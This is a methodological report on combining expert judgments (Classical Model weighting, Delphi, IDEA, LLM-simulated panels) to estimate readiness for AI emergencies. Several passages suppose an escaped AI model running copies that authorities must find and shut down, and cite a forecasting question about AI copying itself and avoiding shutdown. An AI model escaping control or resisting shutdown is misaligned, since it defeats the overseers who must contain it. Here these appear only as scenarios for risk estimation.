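Exercises are the best option if governments will run them and share the results. One exercise can yield several quantities, such as the time to the first alert, the time to reach a cloud provider and the number of copies still running after a day. But an organiser should collect these from several exercises, because one confused duty officer could delay every step of a single exercise.

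Seed questions should require judgment under uncertainty, not just memory, and the briefing material must not contain the answers. If the answers are already public, a facilitator should be present to stop experts from looking them up. Hanea and Nane suggest having one or two specialists help write and test the questions. Those specialists cannot then join the panel, which is a real drawback when few people understand both AI and emergency response.

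### Should skill on the seeds carry over?

The method assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Some of the skill probably carries over. For example, someone whose ranges for ordinary response times are consistently too narrow may well be overconfident about AI incidents too.

The case is weaker for knowledge of the subject. Hanea and Nane say that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They also cite two studies that found an apparent negative relationship between skill at giving quantiles for single quantities and skill at judging how quantities depend on each other. Judging preparedness requires both skills, because it depends on the chances of detection and containment and on whether they tend to fail together.

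One response is to use separate seed questions for separate parts of the problem. B, who builds monitoring tools, might get more weight on detection, and C, an emergency planner, might get more on containment. This is fairer than letting a good record on software tests increase someone's influence over a question about legal powers, but the organiser has to find twice as many seed questions. No set of seed questions can include the unprecedented catastrophe itself, and researchers have not yet shown that people who are more accurate about the short run have better views of long-run risk.

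### How many seeds are enough?

Organisers have traditionally used about ten seed questions. Cooke describes this as a compromise that allows coarse distinctions without exhausting the experts. A common statistical rule of thumb requires at least five expected answers in every interval, which would take 100 seed questions because the outer intervals each have a probability of only 0.05. A looser version requires one expected answer per interval, which takes 20. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts have a full day or more.

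These figures assume that the seeds are independent. Suppose all ten are scores for the same new AI model, which turns out to be much better than anyone expected. One score might fall below an expert's median, five between the median and the 95 percent quantile, and four above that quantile. The expert's accuracy score would be 0.002, although they made only one mistake, underestimating the model.

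*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) examined this problem with simulations and published data. In the simulations, up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts received an accuracy score below 0.05 when the seeds were dependent, though only about 5 percent should have. In three real studies whose seeds repeated the same kinds of quantity across regions and periods, 18 to 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. That estimate depends on assumptions about how the seeds are related, but the seeds clearly carried less information than their number suggests.

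Adding more seed questions of the same kind has limited value. Under Calleo's statistical model, if every pair of seeds has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, a thousand seeds are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. For AI preparedness, 20 seeds drawn from exercises, cyber incidents and legal deadlines would therefore be much better than 50 scores from one company's model evaluations.

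### Use in AI risk work

No AI risk study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used the Classical Model to weight human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists performance weighting among the standard methods in high-stakes fields, but recent AI projects have mostly chosen Delphi or the IDEA protocol. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used IDEA to ask cybersecurity specialists how much AI would help criminals develop malware. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises as training but does not use them to set weights. In a related project, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the experts' separate distributions into a mixture.

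Workload may be one reason, since experts using the methodology already work part-time for up to a month on a single risk model, and 15 or 20 seed questions would add to that. Seed questions are also easiest to find for cyber risks and hardest to find for the loss of control over AI systems, where better evidence about the experts would be most useful.

The closest precedents are probably two of the panels that Calleo reanalysed, one on political violence and one on terrorism and conflict. Like AI preparedness, these subjects involve adversaries and sudden changes. On the terrorism panel, the optimised cut-off gave all the weight to two of the eight experts, and 86 percent of it to one of them.

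The panel on political violence had 21 seed questions, and all 15 experts who answered every one had accuracy scores below 0.001. The model still gave one of them 98 percent of the weight, because weights depend on how experts compare with each other and the optimised cut-off had fallen to about 0.00002. A fixed cut-off of 0.05 would have left no eligible experts. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are probably better when a whole panel is this inaccurate. An organiser who finds this in a preparedness panel should report it before giving any pooled probability.

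## The Delphi method and structured discussion

An organiser who cannot find enough good seed questions can try to improve the experts' judgments before combining them. The Delphi method does this by letting experts react to one another's answers without meeting. Khodyakov (2023) dates it to the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that wanted a reliable expert consensus on questions with no empirical evidence. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) later described an experiment that alternated detailed questionnaires with feedback on the group's opinions.

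RAND's researchers avoided ordinary meetings because the most talkative person often sways the group, even though talking a lot has little to do with knowing the subject. Much of the discussion is also irrelevant or repetitive, and members feel pressure to compromise. A senior official who insists that an agency is ready could silence the one person who has seen it fail an exercise.

### How a Delphi study works

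After each round of questionnaires, the organiser reports the results to the panel without revealing who gave which answer. The feedback normally includes a statistical summary and often the experts' reasons. The organiser combines the final answers, so the experts don't have to agree on a single number.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes an early version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. The organisers asked anyone whose answer fell outside the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, to defend it or reconsider. Suppose nine experts estimate that it would take 4, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20, 24, 30 and 72 hours to detect an incident. Those who said 4, 10, 30 and 72 would be asked to defend their answers or reconsider. The expert who said 72 may know that nobody monitors the system at weekends, which the others need to know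 too. But the expert who said 16 may have guessed, and is never asked for a reason. Dissenters can also avoid having to defend their answers by moving towards the middle.

The organiser needs a stopping rule too. The simplest is to fix the number of rounds in advance. Alternatively, the organiser can stop when answers no longer change much or when the panel agrees closely enough. Waiting for agreement is risky because panels usually converge if given enough rounds. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged markedly in most cases, with the spread narrowing from round to round. A split that remains after three rounds is useful information, and further rounds may only wear down the minority.

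### Learning from reasons or giving in

Experts may converge because they have heard good reasons or because they don't want to stand out. The panel of three shows how different the results can be. If A, B and C each move halfway towards their mean of 0.49, they seem much closer to agreement, but the mean doesn't change. Suppose instead that they share their reasons. B explains that no agency has the power to order a shutdown, and C explains that the monitors do not cover rented machines. If everyone accepts both points, all three put detection and containment at 0.30 each, and their product is 0.09.

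| Panel's estimates | A | B | C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.90 | 0.285 | 0.285 | 0.49 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the mean | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Everyone accepts B's and C's reasons | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Experts who hear good reasons can revise their estimates to values outside the panel's original range, which cannot happen if they simply move towards the middle. If the feedback contained only the overall probabilities, the experts would not see those reasons, and B and C might never discover that they doubted different things.

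Conformity can also make experts look more accurate. If preparedness turned out to be adequate, the three experts' average Brier score would improve from 0.344 for their first answers to 0.280 after they moved halfway to the mean, even though they had learned nothing about the institutions. The mean's score would be 0.259 in both cases. To show that feedback helps, a researcher therefore has to check whether the combined estimate improves, not just the individual ones. Under some averaging rules, conformity can even change which outcome the panel rates as more likely. The panel's logarithmic pool would fall from 0.53 to 0.49, so adequate preparedness would be rated slightly less likely than not instead of slightly more likely.

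An organiser could separate the two causes by randomly assigning experts to see only the panel's numbers, only its reasons, both or neither. If the numbers alone moved people as far as the numbers and reasons together, the reasons probably had little effect. A stricter test is to give experts false figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar test, in which a cybersecurity expert reviewed 12 probabilities. Three of the estimates and the reasons given for them had been falsified, and the expert objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it is only one person in a field with plenty of data. Someone judging an unprecedented AI incident has less evidence to rely on when 20 colleagues disagree.

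Experts' written explanations may not reveal conformity. *Scalable Delphi* analyzes a human panel that estimated how much AI would help ransomware gangs. The spread of answers fell by about a quarter between rounds, but the experts rarely mentioned the panel's average when explaining their estimates. Moving towards the average can still be sensible, since the opinions of equally well-informed colleagues are evidence, but it makes the final answers less independent than the first ones.

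*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a report that RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires. Comparing Delphi's accuracy with that of other methods requires experiments on questions with known answers, because the amount of agreement Delphi produces cannot establish how accurate it is.

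Two panels of cybersecurity experts illustrate why. Both estimated the chance that criminals would successfully develop malware with help from AI models at five levels of ability. *Scalable Delphi* reports that the panels' estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Whatever the true probabilities, at least one panel must have been wrong by an average of 8.3 points or more, even if its members agreed perfectly.

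### A Delphi panel of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues ran their three rounds between September and November 2025. Their 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each had at least two years of relevant experience or three substantial research contributions. Of the experts whose employers the study lists, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and nine at companies developing the most advanced AI. This mix is reasonable for judging the dangers of AI, but it includes few people who would have to manage an emergency.

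Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, under each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments kept their existing practices but added no new AI-specific safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

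Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, that number fell to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 remained at 5 percent or more. The table shows four of the risks with the highest expected severity.

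| Risk | Catastrophe under business as usual | Catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The count of 18 is uncertain. The mean for false information was 12.8 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1, so that risk could fall on either side of the threshold. The severity scale also had a gap, because a loss of 50 billion dollars was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Adding the 18 probabilities would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and the experts did not estimate that chance.

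The researchers applied a formal consensus rule to five-point ratings of how vulnerable different groups and sectors were and how responsible each group was for dealing with a risk, but not to these probabilities. The main text requires at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 percent to be exactly on it, while a supplement gives the second figure as 50 percent. If 55 percent of experts chose 5, 37 percent chose 4 and the rest chose lower numbers, they would reach consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the main text's. For severity, the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

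It is hard to tell how much the rounds contributed. The study has 14 supplementary files, but none is specifically about how much answers changed between rounds. The researchers have released their data, so others may be able to work it out. Small changes would still be hard to interpret, because later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. Only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. If the people who left disagreed with the rest, the panel would have appeared to converge even if nobody changed their mind.

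The feedback may have influenced the experts. They saw histograms and their colleagues' comments, with AI-written summaries above the comments. One summary of 12 comments about AI systems pursuing their own goals included the claim that, for pragmatic mitigations, "skepticism dominates". But 125 panelists had claimed expertise in that risk, so the 12 comments may not have been typical. A Delphi organiser should at least check such summaries for claims about which view is most common.

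### What the study says about preparedness

The difference between the scenarios is the most useful result for judging preparedness. On average, experts thought practical efforts would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by nearly half, to 12 percent. Saeri and colleagues say many risk frameworks would consider even a lower chance intolerable. If all this is right, existing safeguards are inadequate by those standards, and moderate improvements would not be enough.

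However, the experts did not say which mitigations would work, what they would cost or whether institutions could carry them out. The researchers deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have assumed thorough testing before release, and another might have assumed new emergency powers. If both lowered their estimates from 20 to 10 percent, the average would make them appear to agree about a policy when they had different ones in mind.

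The risk closest to the preparedness question was "governance failure", meaning regulation and oversight that cannot keep pace with AI. The panel gave it about a 14 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. An expert who was certain that governance is weak could still have given a low number, because the panel was estimating the chance that weak governance would cause catastrophic harm.

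The study's summary page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes three implications to the experts, including a need for enforceable rules and international coordination. The panel rated governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI as most responsible for addressing the risks, and some experts called for regulation in their comments. But the study did not test whether those policies would work, so the recommendations depend partly on the researchers' reasoning.

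### The IDEA protocol in AI risk models

The IDEA protocol gives discussion a larger role. Experts investigate the question, make private estimates, discuss them as a group, and then estimate again. The organiser aggregates the second set of estimates. But if the experts speak under their own names, the most talkative or senior may regain some of the influence that Delphi's anonymity was meant to remove.

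*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA to connect AI systems' test results to real-world harm. It breaks an attack into steps and asks experts how likely each step is to succeed if a particular benchmark task is the hardest one that the attacker's AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty shows how each expert thinks the risk would grow as AI improves.

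During the discussion, superforecasters ask the specialists, who may have little practice with probabilities, to explain their reasons. The same people answer every question in a risk model. To combine the model's steps, the researchers use a simulation in which each run takes all its values from one expert. This avoids combining one person's view of a step with another's incompatible view of the next.

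An organiser could adapt this approach to preparedness by asking experts how likely the authorities are to contain an escaped model within 72 hours, given the hardest task the model can perform. The answers might show that the authorities could cope with today's models but not with those expected in two years, a difference that a single question about whether society is prepared would miss.

### A Delphi study that looks for disagreement

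A *policy Delphi* is meant to draw out the range of opinions and the reasons behind them, which suits questions without a single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, ran one on European AI governance in mid-2024. Of the 203 people they invited, 29 took part, with 22 answering in the first round, 19 in the second, and only 12 in both. The researchers let new people join and did not report the first round's results in full, because they wanted a variety of views and did not need the panel to agree.

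Respondents rated separately how likely and how desirable various developments were. About 81 percent thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation, and 86 percent considered that undesirable. Also, 86 percent wanted strong global institutions for governing AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 percent thought they were likely. Asking only one of these questions would have made the panel look either much more hopeful or much less interested in global governance than it was.

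The experts in the study also rated enforcement resources highest among the factors that would keep European regulation effective as AI changed, above the EU AI Act's risk-based approach and technology-neutral definitions. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that effective regulation depends more on implementation than on drafting. The panel included at most two people from industry in each round, which probably affected its opposition to self-regulation more than its view of enforcement.

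Even here, the label "consensus" can be misleading. The researchers combined neighbouring answers and called 80 percent or more a high level of consensus. By that rule, the panel reached a high level of consensus that severe safety restrictions on larger AI models were "neutral to unlikely" in the next few years, although half of the people counted in that consensus had chosen the neutral option.

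### Eight weeks of argument between opponents

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people with opposing views of AI risk could resolve their disagreement. The project followed the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had found large differences between domain experts and generalist forecasters. The institute recruited 11 domain experts who were concerned about existential catastrophe from AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds.

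The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of this small change had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release, which had made them more hopeful about society's response.

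Lack of effort does not seem to explain the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Near-term events did not explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

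The groups differed more fundamentally in how they thought about the future. Sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction. The groups also disagreed about how well society would respond to dangerous AI. Their forecasts were closer over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of extinction or other very bad outcomes from AI within a thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent.

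For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. The researchers suggest that participants might just follow their peers, but think it more likely that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new information. When experts in an ordinary Delphi study move towards the panel's average, it is similarly unclear whether they are following their peers or treating their peers' views as evidence.

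The two groups could agree about preparedness even though their final medians differ by a factor of about 170. Several sceptics considered even a 1 percent risk very high. If a government set its limit for existential risk at one in 10,000, both medians would exceed it, so either estimate would lead to the same conclusion.

### Panels simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with language models. In *Scalable Delphi*, a model plays five specialists, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another instance mediates by summarising their estimates and arguments between rounds.

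The researchers first tested the approach on questions with known answers, asking simulated panels to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the real scores. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for simply averaging the other agents' scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions lost most of their accuracy. These tests used only one round, so they show that the models can make good estimates but not whether the Delphi process improves them.

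The later rounds mostly produced agreement. In a replication of the ransomware study, different personas played by the same model initially gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart on average, and mediation reduced this to 0.5. Answers from the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8 points before mediation and 4.4 after. Anyone who looked at only one panel would badly underestimate the uncertainty. The researchers recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the differences between models instead.

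Simulated experts can also make the same mistake together. The ransomware briefing gave a 30 percent chance that a victim would pay and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of a payment, but four of the five panelists in each simulated panel began by multiplying the two figures, which gives $165,000. When the researchers clarified the wording, the estimates moved much closer to those of the human experts.

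Comparing a simulated panel with human experts is a weak test of its accuracy. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel was only 5 points away from one human panel on average, but the two human panels were much further apart, so the model could not have matched both. Simulated panels are more convincing as a cheap way to find ambiguous questions before recruiting people, or to see how new evidence might change an estimate. A simulated panel judging national preparedness would still lack what officials know about failed exercises and missing equipment, unless the briefing included it.

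## How the methods compare when the answers are known

Most direct tests of these methods compare equal weights with performance weights. Every study that uses Cooke's Classical Model includes seed questions, so an analyst can pool the same experts' answers both ways and see which pool scores better. Delphi doesn't require seed questions, so a Delphi study may leave no way to check how accurate its panel was.

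### Why the weights need new questions

An *in-sample* test scores the weights on the seed questions used to set them, while an *out-of-sample* test scores them on other questions.

Suppose ten experts know nothing about a subject and answer ten yes/no seed questions by tossing coins. There is an 85 percent chance that at least one of them gets seven or more right. If the organiser gives that expert all the weight, the pool will be right on at least 70 percent of the seed questions, but the organiser should expect it to be right on only 50 percent of new ones.

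The ideal test would use the answers to the target questions, but those seldom become known. Researchers therefore use *cross-validation*, in which they set the weights using some of the seed questions and test them on the rest. With ten seed questions, they can set the weights using eight, test them on the other two, and average the results over all 45 possible pairs of test questions.

### Performance weights against equal weights

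The main comparison comes from Colson and Cooke (2017), *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. They collected 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions, and measured performance by the Classical Model's combined score (accuracy times information).

In-sample, performance weights outperformed equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and their combined score was typically 3.4 times as high. Out-of-sample, with 80 percent of the seeds used to set the weights, they did better in 26 studies and the typical ratio fell to 1.4. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur about one time in a thousand. Much of the fall probably occurs because the weights are no longer tested on the same questions used to set them. Some of it may come from the small size of the tests,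 because a test with two questions has only five possible accuracy scores and can hide large differences.

The results varied widely. In a study of flight crew errors, performance weights scored 7.5 times as high as equal weights out of sample. In a study of surgical procedures, they scored less than half as high as equal weights out of sample, although they had scored higher in sample.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts. Performance weights did better out-of-sample in 42 of them, with a typical ratio of 1.6. The advantage depended mostly on the best expert's accuracy score, and less on the number of experts or seed questions. The ratio was 2.1 where that score was above 0.5 and 1.2 elsewhere. Performance weighting therefore helps little when a panel has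 no outstanding member, and nobody knows whether a panel on AI preparedness has one until the seed questions resolve.

### How many experts are accurate?

*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019), an earlier version of the 49-study analysis, reports that only 133 of 516 experts (26 percent) had an accuracy score of at least 0.05. If every expert's probabilities had been right, about 490 should have reached that score. The subjects ranged from volcanoes and airport safety to terrorism and geopolitics, so the problem isn't confined to one field.

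The true share of accurate experts may be somewhat higher. Experts who answer more questions are more likely to fail for the same degree of overconfidence, and the count does not adjust for this. Calleo's simulations also showed that related seed questions can make good experts fail. These problems make the exact figure uncertain, but they do not justify assuming that a typical expert's 90 percent range contains the true answer 90 percent of the time.

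Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts reflect skill or luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mix of the panel's answers, and repeated this 1,000 times for each study. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average accuracy score should have exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. By their estimate, luck could still account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

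The researchers go too far in treating this as a refutation of equal weighting. Even if some experts are consistently better than others, ten questions may be too few to show which ones. The shuffling test shows that the experts differ in skill, but only an out-of-sample test can show that the weights favor the more skilled experts.

### The dispute over cross-validation

The early case for performance weights rested mainly on in-sample results. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested them out-of-sample by removing one seed question at a time, recalculating the weights without it, and using them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods compared were equally good, performance weights would still do better in at least 9 of 14 studies about a fifth of the time.

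*The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (Lin and Cheng, 2009) used the same approach on a larger set of 40 studies. The Classical Model's score dropped considerably out of sample, and it no longer clearly beat equal weights. Both methods did significantly better than the best expert alone. Lin and Cheng concluded that seed questions might still help identify good experts, but that it was unclear whether they were worth the effort.

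The small number of seed questions could plausibly explain these doubts. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, compares a perfectly calibrated expert with an overconfident one, whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time. The overconfident expert gets the higher accuracy score 24 percent of the time with five seed questions, and still does 14 percent of the time with ten.

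Cooke's main reply is that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert always gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another always gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, they have done equally well and deserve equal weights, so the pool gives heads 0.5. Now remove one of the tails. The first expert has done better on the remaining nine tosses and gets four times the second expert's weight, which raises the pool's probability of heads to 0.68. The pool is then tested on the missing tail, to which it gives a probability of only 0.32. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake, so every removal favours the expert who was wrong about the missing toss.

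The bias in this example is real, but the exact tie between heads and tails exaggerates it. If someone tosses a fair coin nine times, sets the weights from the results and then predicts a new toss, the pool typically gives the actual outcome a probability of about 0.43 (the geometric mean over all possible results), while equal weights give it 0.5. Weights based on a few tosses are worse here because they follow chance runs of heads or tails. The Classical Model uses a different score, so this calculation does not show how large the bias was in Clemen's test or in Lin and Cheng's, but it suggests that part of what they found could have been genuine.

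Other tests split the seed questions into two groups instead of removing one at a time. *Response to discussants* (Cooke 2008), by the model's inventor, took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split the questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons, although the two comparisons from each panel are not fully independent. A later team led by Justin Eggstaff tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weights did better in 45 of them.

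Some of the disagreement is about software. Colson and Cooke point out that Lin and Cheng's scores for some studies differ greatly from the published ones, and that Lin and Cheng did not report checking their program against Excalibur, the standard software. Eggstaff's program contained errors, but Colson and Cooke corrected these before using it, and its results then matched Excalibur's exactly.

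Even a good average result does not show that the weights in any one study are right. A 2018 panel on ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seeds. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights using different groups of 13 seeds, seven experts each got no weight with some groups and all of the weight with others. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general, not any specific set of weights.

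### Who ran the tests

Cooke invented the Classical Model and co-wrote both the 33-study and the 49-study comparisons. The comparisons also use the model's own score to evaluate equal weights, and the organisers of the underlying studies had already chosen the model and managed to find seed questions. This doesn't make the results wrong, and critics can repeat the calculations because the data are public. But the evidence would be stronger if a team with no stake in the result had picked the studies and the score in advance.

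In a commentary for Resources, Cooke also cites the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The project identified superforecasters by selecting the top 2 percent of more than 3,000 people. This supports the general idea of using past performance. However, Cooke acknowledges that scientific panels do not have thousands of candidates or years of data on them, and a preparedness panel would have the same limitation.

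Cross-validation also cannot show whether skill on the seeds carries over to the target questions, because it only tests the weights on other seeds.

### A better estimate or a better range?

The combined score does not show the trade-off between how narrow the pool's ranges are and how trustworthy they are. In the 49 studies, the average out-of-sample accuracy score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, so equal weights represented uncertainty more accurately. Performance weights had the higher combined score because they were more informative. In the 33-study comparison, their information score was about twice as high when at least half the seeds were used to set the weights, which corresponds roughly to halving the width of a 90 percent range.

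The choice between equal weights and performance weights depends on the decision. Suppose experts estimate how long it would take to shut down every copy of an escaped AI model. Equal weights give a 90 percent range of 10 to 90 hours, and performance weights give 25 to 65. If the deadline is 72 hours, the narrower range makes success look very likely, while the wider one leaves a substantial chance of failure. A government that mainly fears a late shutdown has reason to prefer the wider range unless it has good evidence for the narrower one.

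The results differ for central estimates. Cooke and colleagues compared three single-number forecasts with the true answers to 570 seed questions. The simplest was the average of the experts' medians. The other two were medians of the experts' pooled distributions, one with equal weights and one with performance weights.

| Single-number forecast | Typical error, relative to the average of medians |
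|---|---|
| Average of the experts' medians | 100% |
| Median of the equally weighted pool | 68% |
| Median of the performance-weighted pool | 61% |

The researchers describe these gains as error reductions of 46 and 65 percent, but their figures are ratios of 1.46 and 1.65, so the errors were about 32 and 39 percent smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12 percent in an in-sample test, which favours them.

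One question illustrates the benefit of pooling distributions. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high answers pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200. An organiser who asks only for each expert's best guess loses this advantage.

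Other evidence on central estimates is mixed. In his 2008 reply, Cooke mentions an earlier experiment that found no significant difference between equal and performance weights in how close their medians came to the truth. Eggstaff's team found that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74 percent of out-of-sample predictions. The 75 million predictions all came from overlapping splits of 62 studies, so they provide far less evidence than 75 million independent predictions would.

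All these comparisons concern quantities, not probabilities of events like those that A, B and C gave.

### Does Delphi improve accuracy?

The evidence for Delphi is less precise. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report that in earlier research accuracy sometimes improved from one round to the next, but not always. Critical reviews found that experts' answers may converge without getting closer to the truth. Improvement seems to depend on giving experts each other's reasons as well as their numbers.

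Delphi avoids some of the pressures of face-to-face discussion, but its restrictions create other problems. Hanea and colleagues describe a Delphi study of probability distributions that had long delays, possibly because the experts could not clear up confusion by talking to each other or the facilitator.

Hanea and colleagues tested the IDEA protocol, which lets experts talk to each other, in the same tournament that the Good Judgment Project won. Over four years, 150 participants, typically in groups of about ten, gave probabilities for 155 geopolitical, economic and military questions. The correlation between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion, which eases the worry that discussion leads everyone to make the same mistakes and so makes averaging their answers less useful.

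This doesn't settle whether IDEA is better than Delphi or the Classical Model. In *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021) knew of no experiment large enough to compare the Classical Model, IDEA and SHELF (a method in which a facilitator helps the experts agree on one distribution). Many comparisons of whole protocols are therefore inferences from separate studies that used different experts and questions.

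### Adding performance weights to IDEA

Organisers can combine discussion with performance weights, as Hemming, Hanea and colleagues did in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, using forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Fifty-eight volunteers, randomly divided into eight groups, followed the IDEA protocol to answer 13 questions by email about future monitoring results, such as how much bleached coral a survey would find. An earlier analysis of the same exercise found that discussion and feedback improved their judgments.

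The researchers then converted the final ranges to the quantiles that the Classical Model needs and pooled them in several ways. The table gives the median result for the eight groups.

| Pooling rule | Accuracy score | Information score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the experts' limits and best guesses | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Equally weighted pool of distributions | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
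| Performance-weighted pools with the best-scoring cut-off | 0.36 | About 1.6 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Performance weights made the ranges narrower without lowering the typical accuracy score. The gain was modest, and it might shrink or disappear on new questions because the test was in-sample. For some groups, performance weights with the best-scoring cut-off made the central estimate worse than the median member's. Switching from averaging the experts' numbers, the usual last step in IDEA, to pooling their distributions again brought the larger improvement.

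The handling of true answers of zero affected the accuracy scores more than the choice of weights did. Two questions had a true answer of zero, but the Classical Model required quantiles slightly above zero, so correct answers could count as misses. After the researchers adjusted for this, the median accuracy score rose above 0.53 for every method except averaging the experts' numbers. Seed questions about rare AI incidents are likely to cause the same problem, because the true count will often be zero.

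Hemming and colleagues also struggled to write seed questions about future events that would resolve within three to six months, even though the reef is closely monitored.

### Choosing between the methods

Time is a major constraint on combining all three methods. According to published advice, an expert can reasonably answer about 20 questions in a day, although some organisers have asked many more. Fifteen seed questions would leave only five about preparedness itself, and repeating them after discussion would take more time.

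| | Equal weighting | Performance weighting | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Experts' answers and an averaging rule | The same answers, plus seed questions from a relevant field | Answers over several rounds, feedback with reasons, and a pooling rule |
| What is validated | Nothing, unless the organiser adds seed questions | Each expert and the pool, but only on the seeds | Nothing, unless the organiser adds seed questions; agreement does not count |
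| Cost | Lowest | High: someone must find and test the seeds, and the analyst needs statistical training | Moderate to high: the rounds take time and experts may drop out |
| Main failure | Poor judges count as much as good ones, and ranges can be too wide to use | Luck on a few seeds can decide the weights | Experts can converge without becoming more accurate |
| Does the evidence carry over to preparedness? | Partly: averaging reduces independent errors on any subject, but not shared ones | Plausibly for response times in exercises; the main tests did not cover yes/no verdicts | Weakly: exchanging reasons should help, but the gains are not reliable even when answers are known |

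## When the panel's views on the parts contradict its overall verdict

The methods so far combine experts' answers to one question at a time. But preparedness has several parts, and a panel's answers about the parts may contradict its answer about the whole. Suppose the organiser asks A, B and C for yes/no votes instead of probabilities, and each votes yes on anything they think is more likely than not.

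| Expert | Would someone detect the incident in time (D)? | Could the authorities contain it (R)? | Both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
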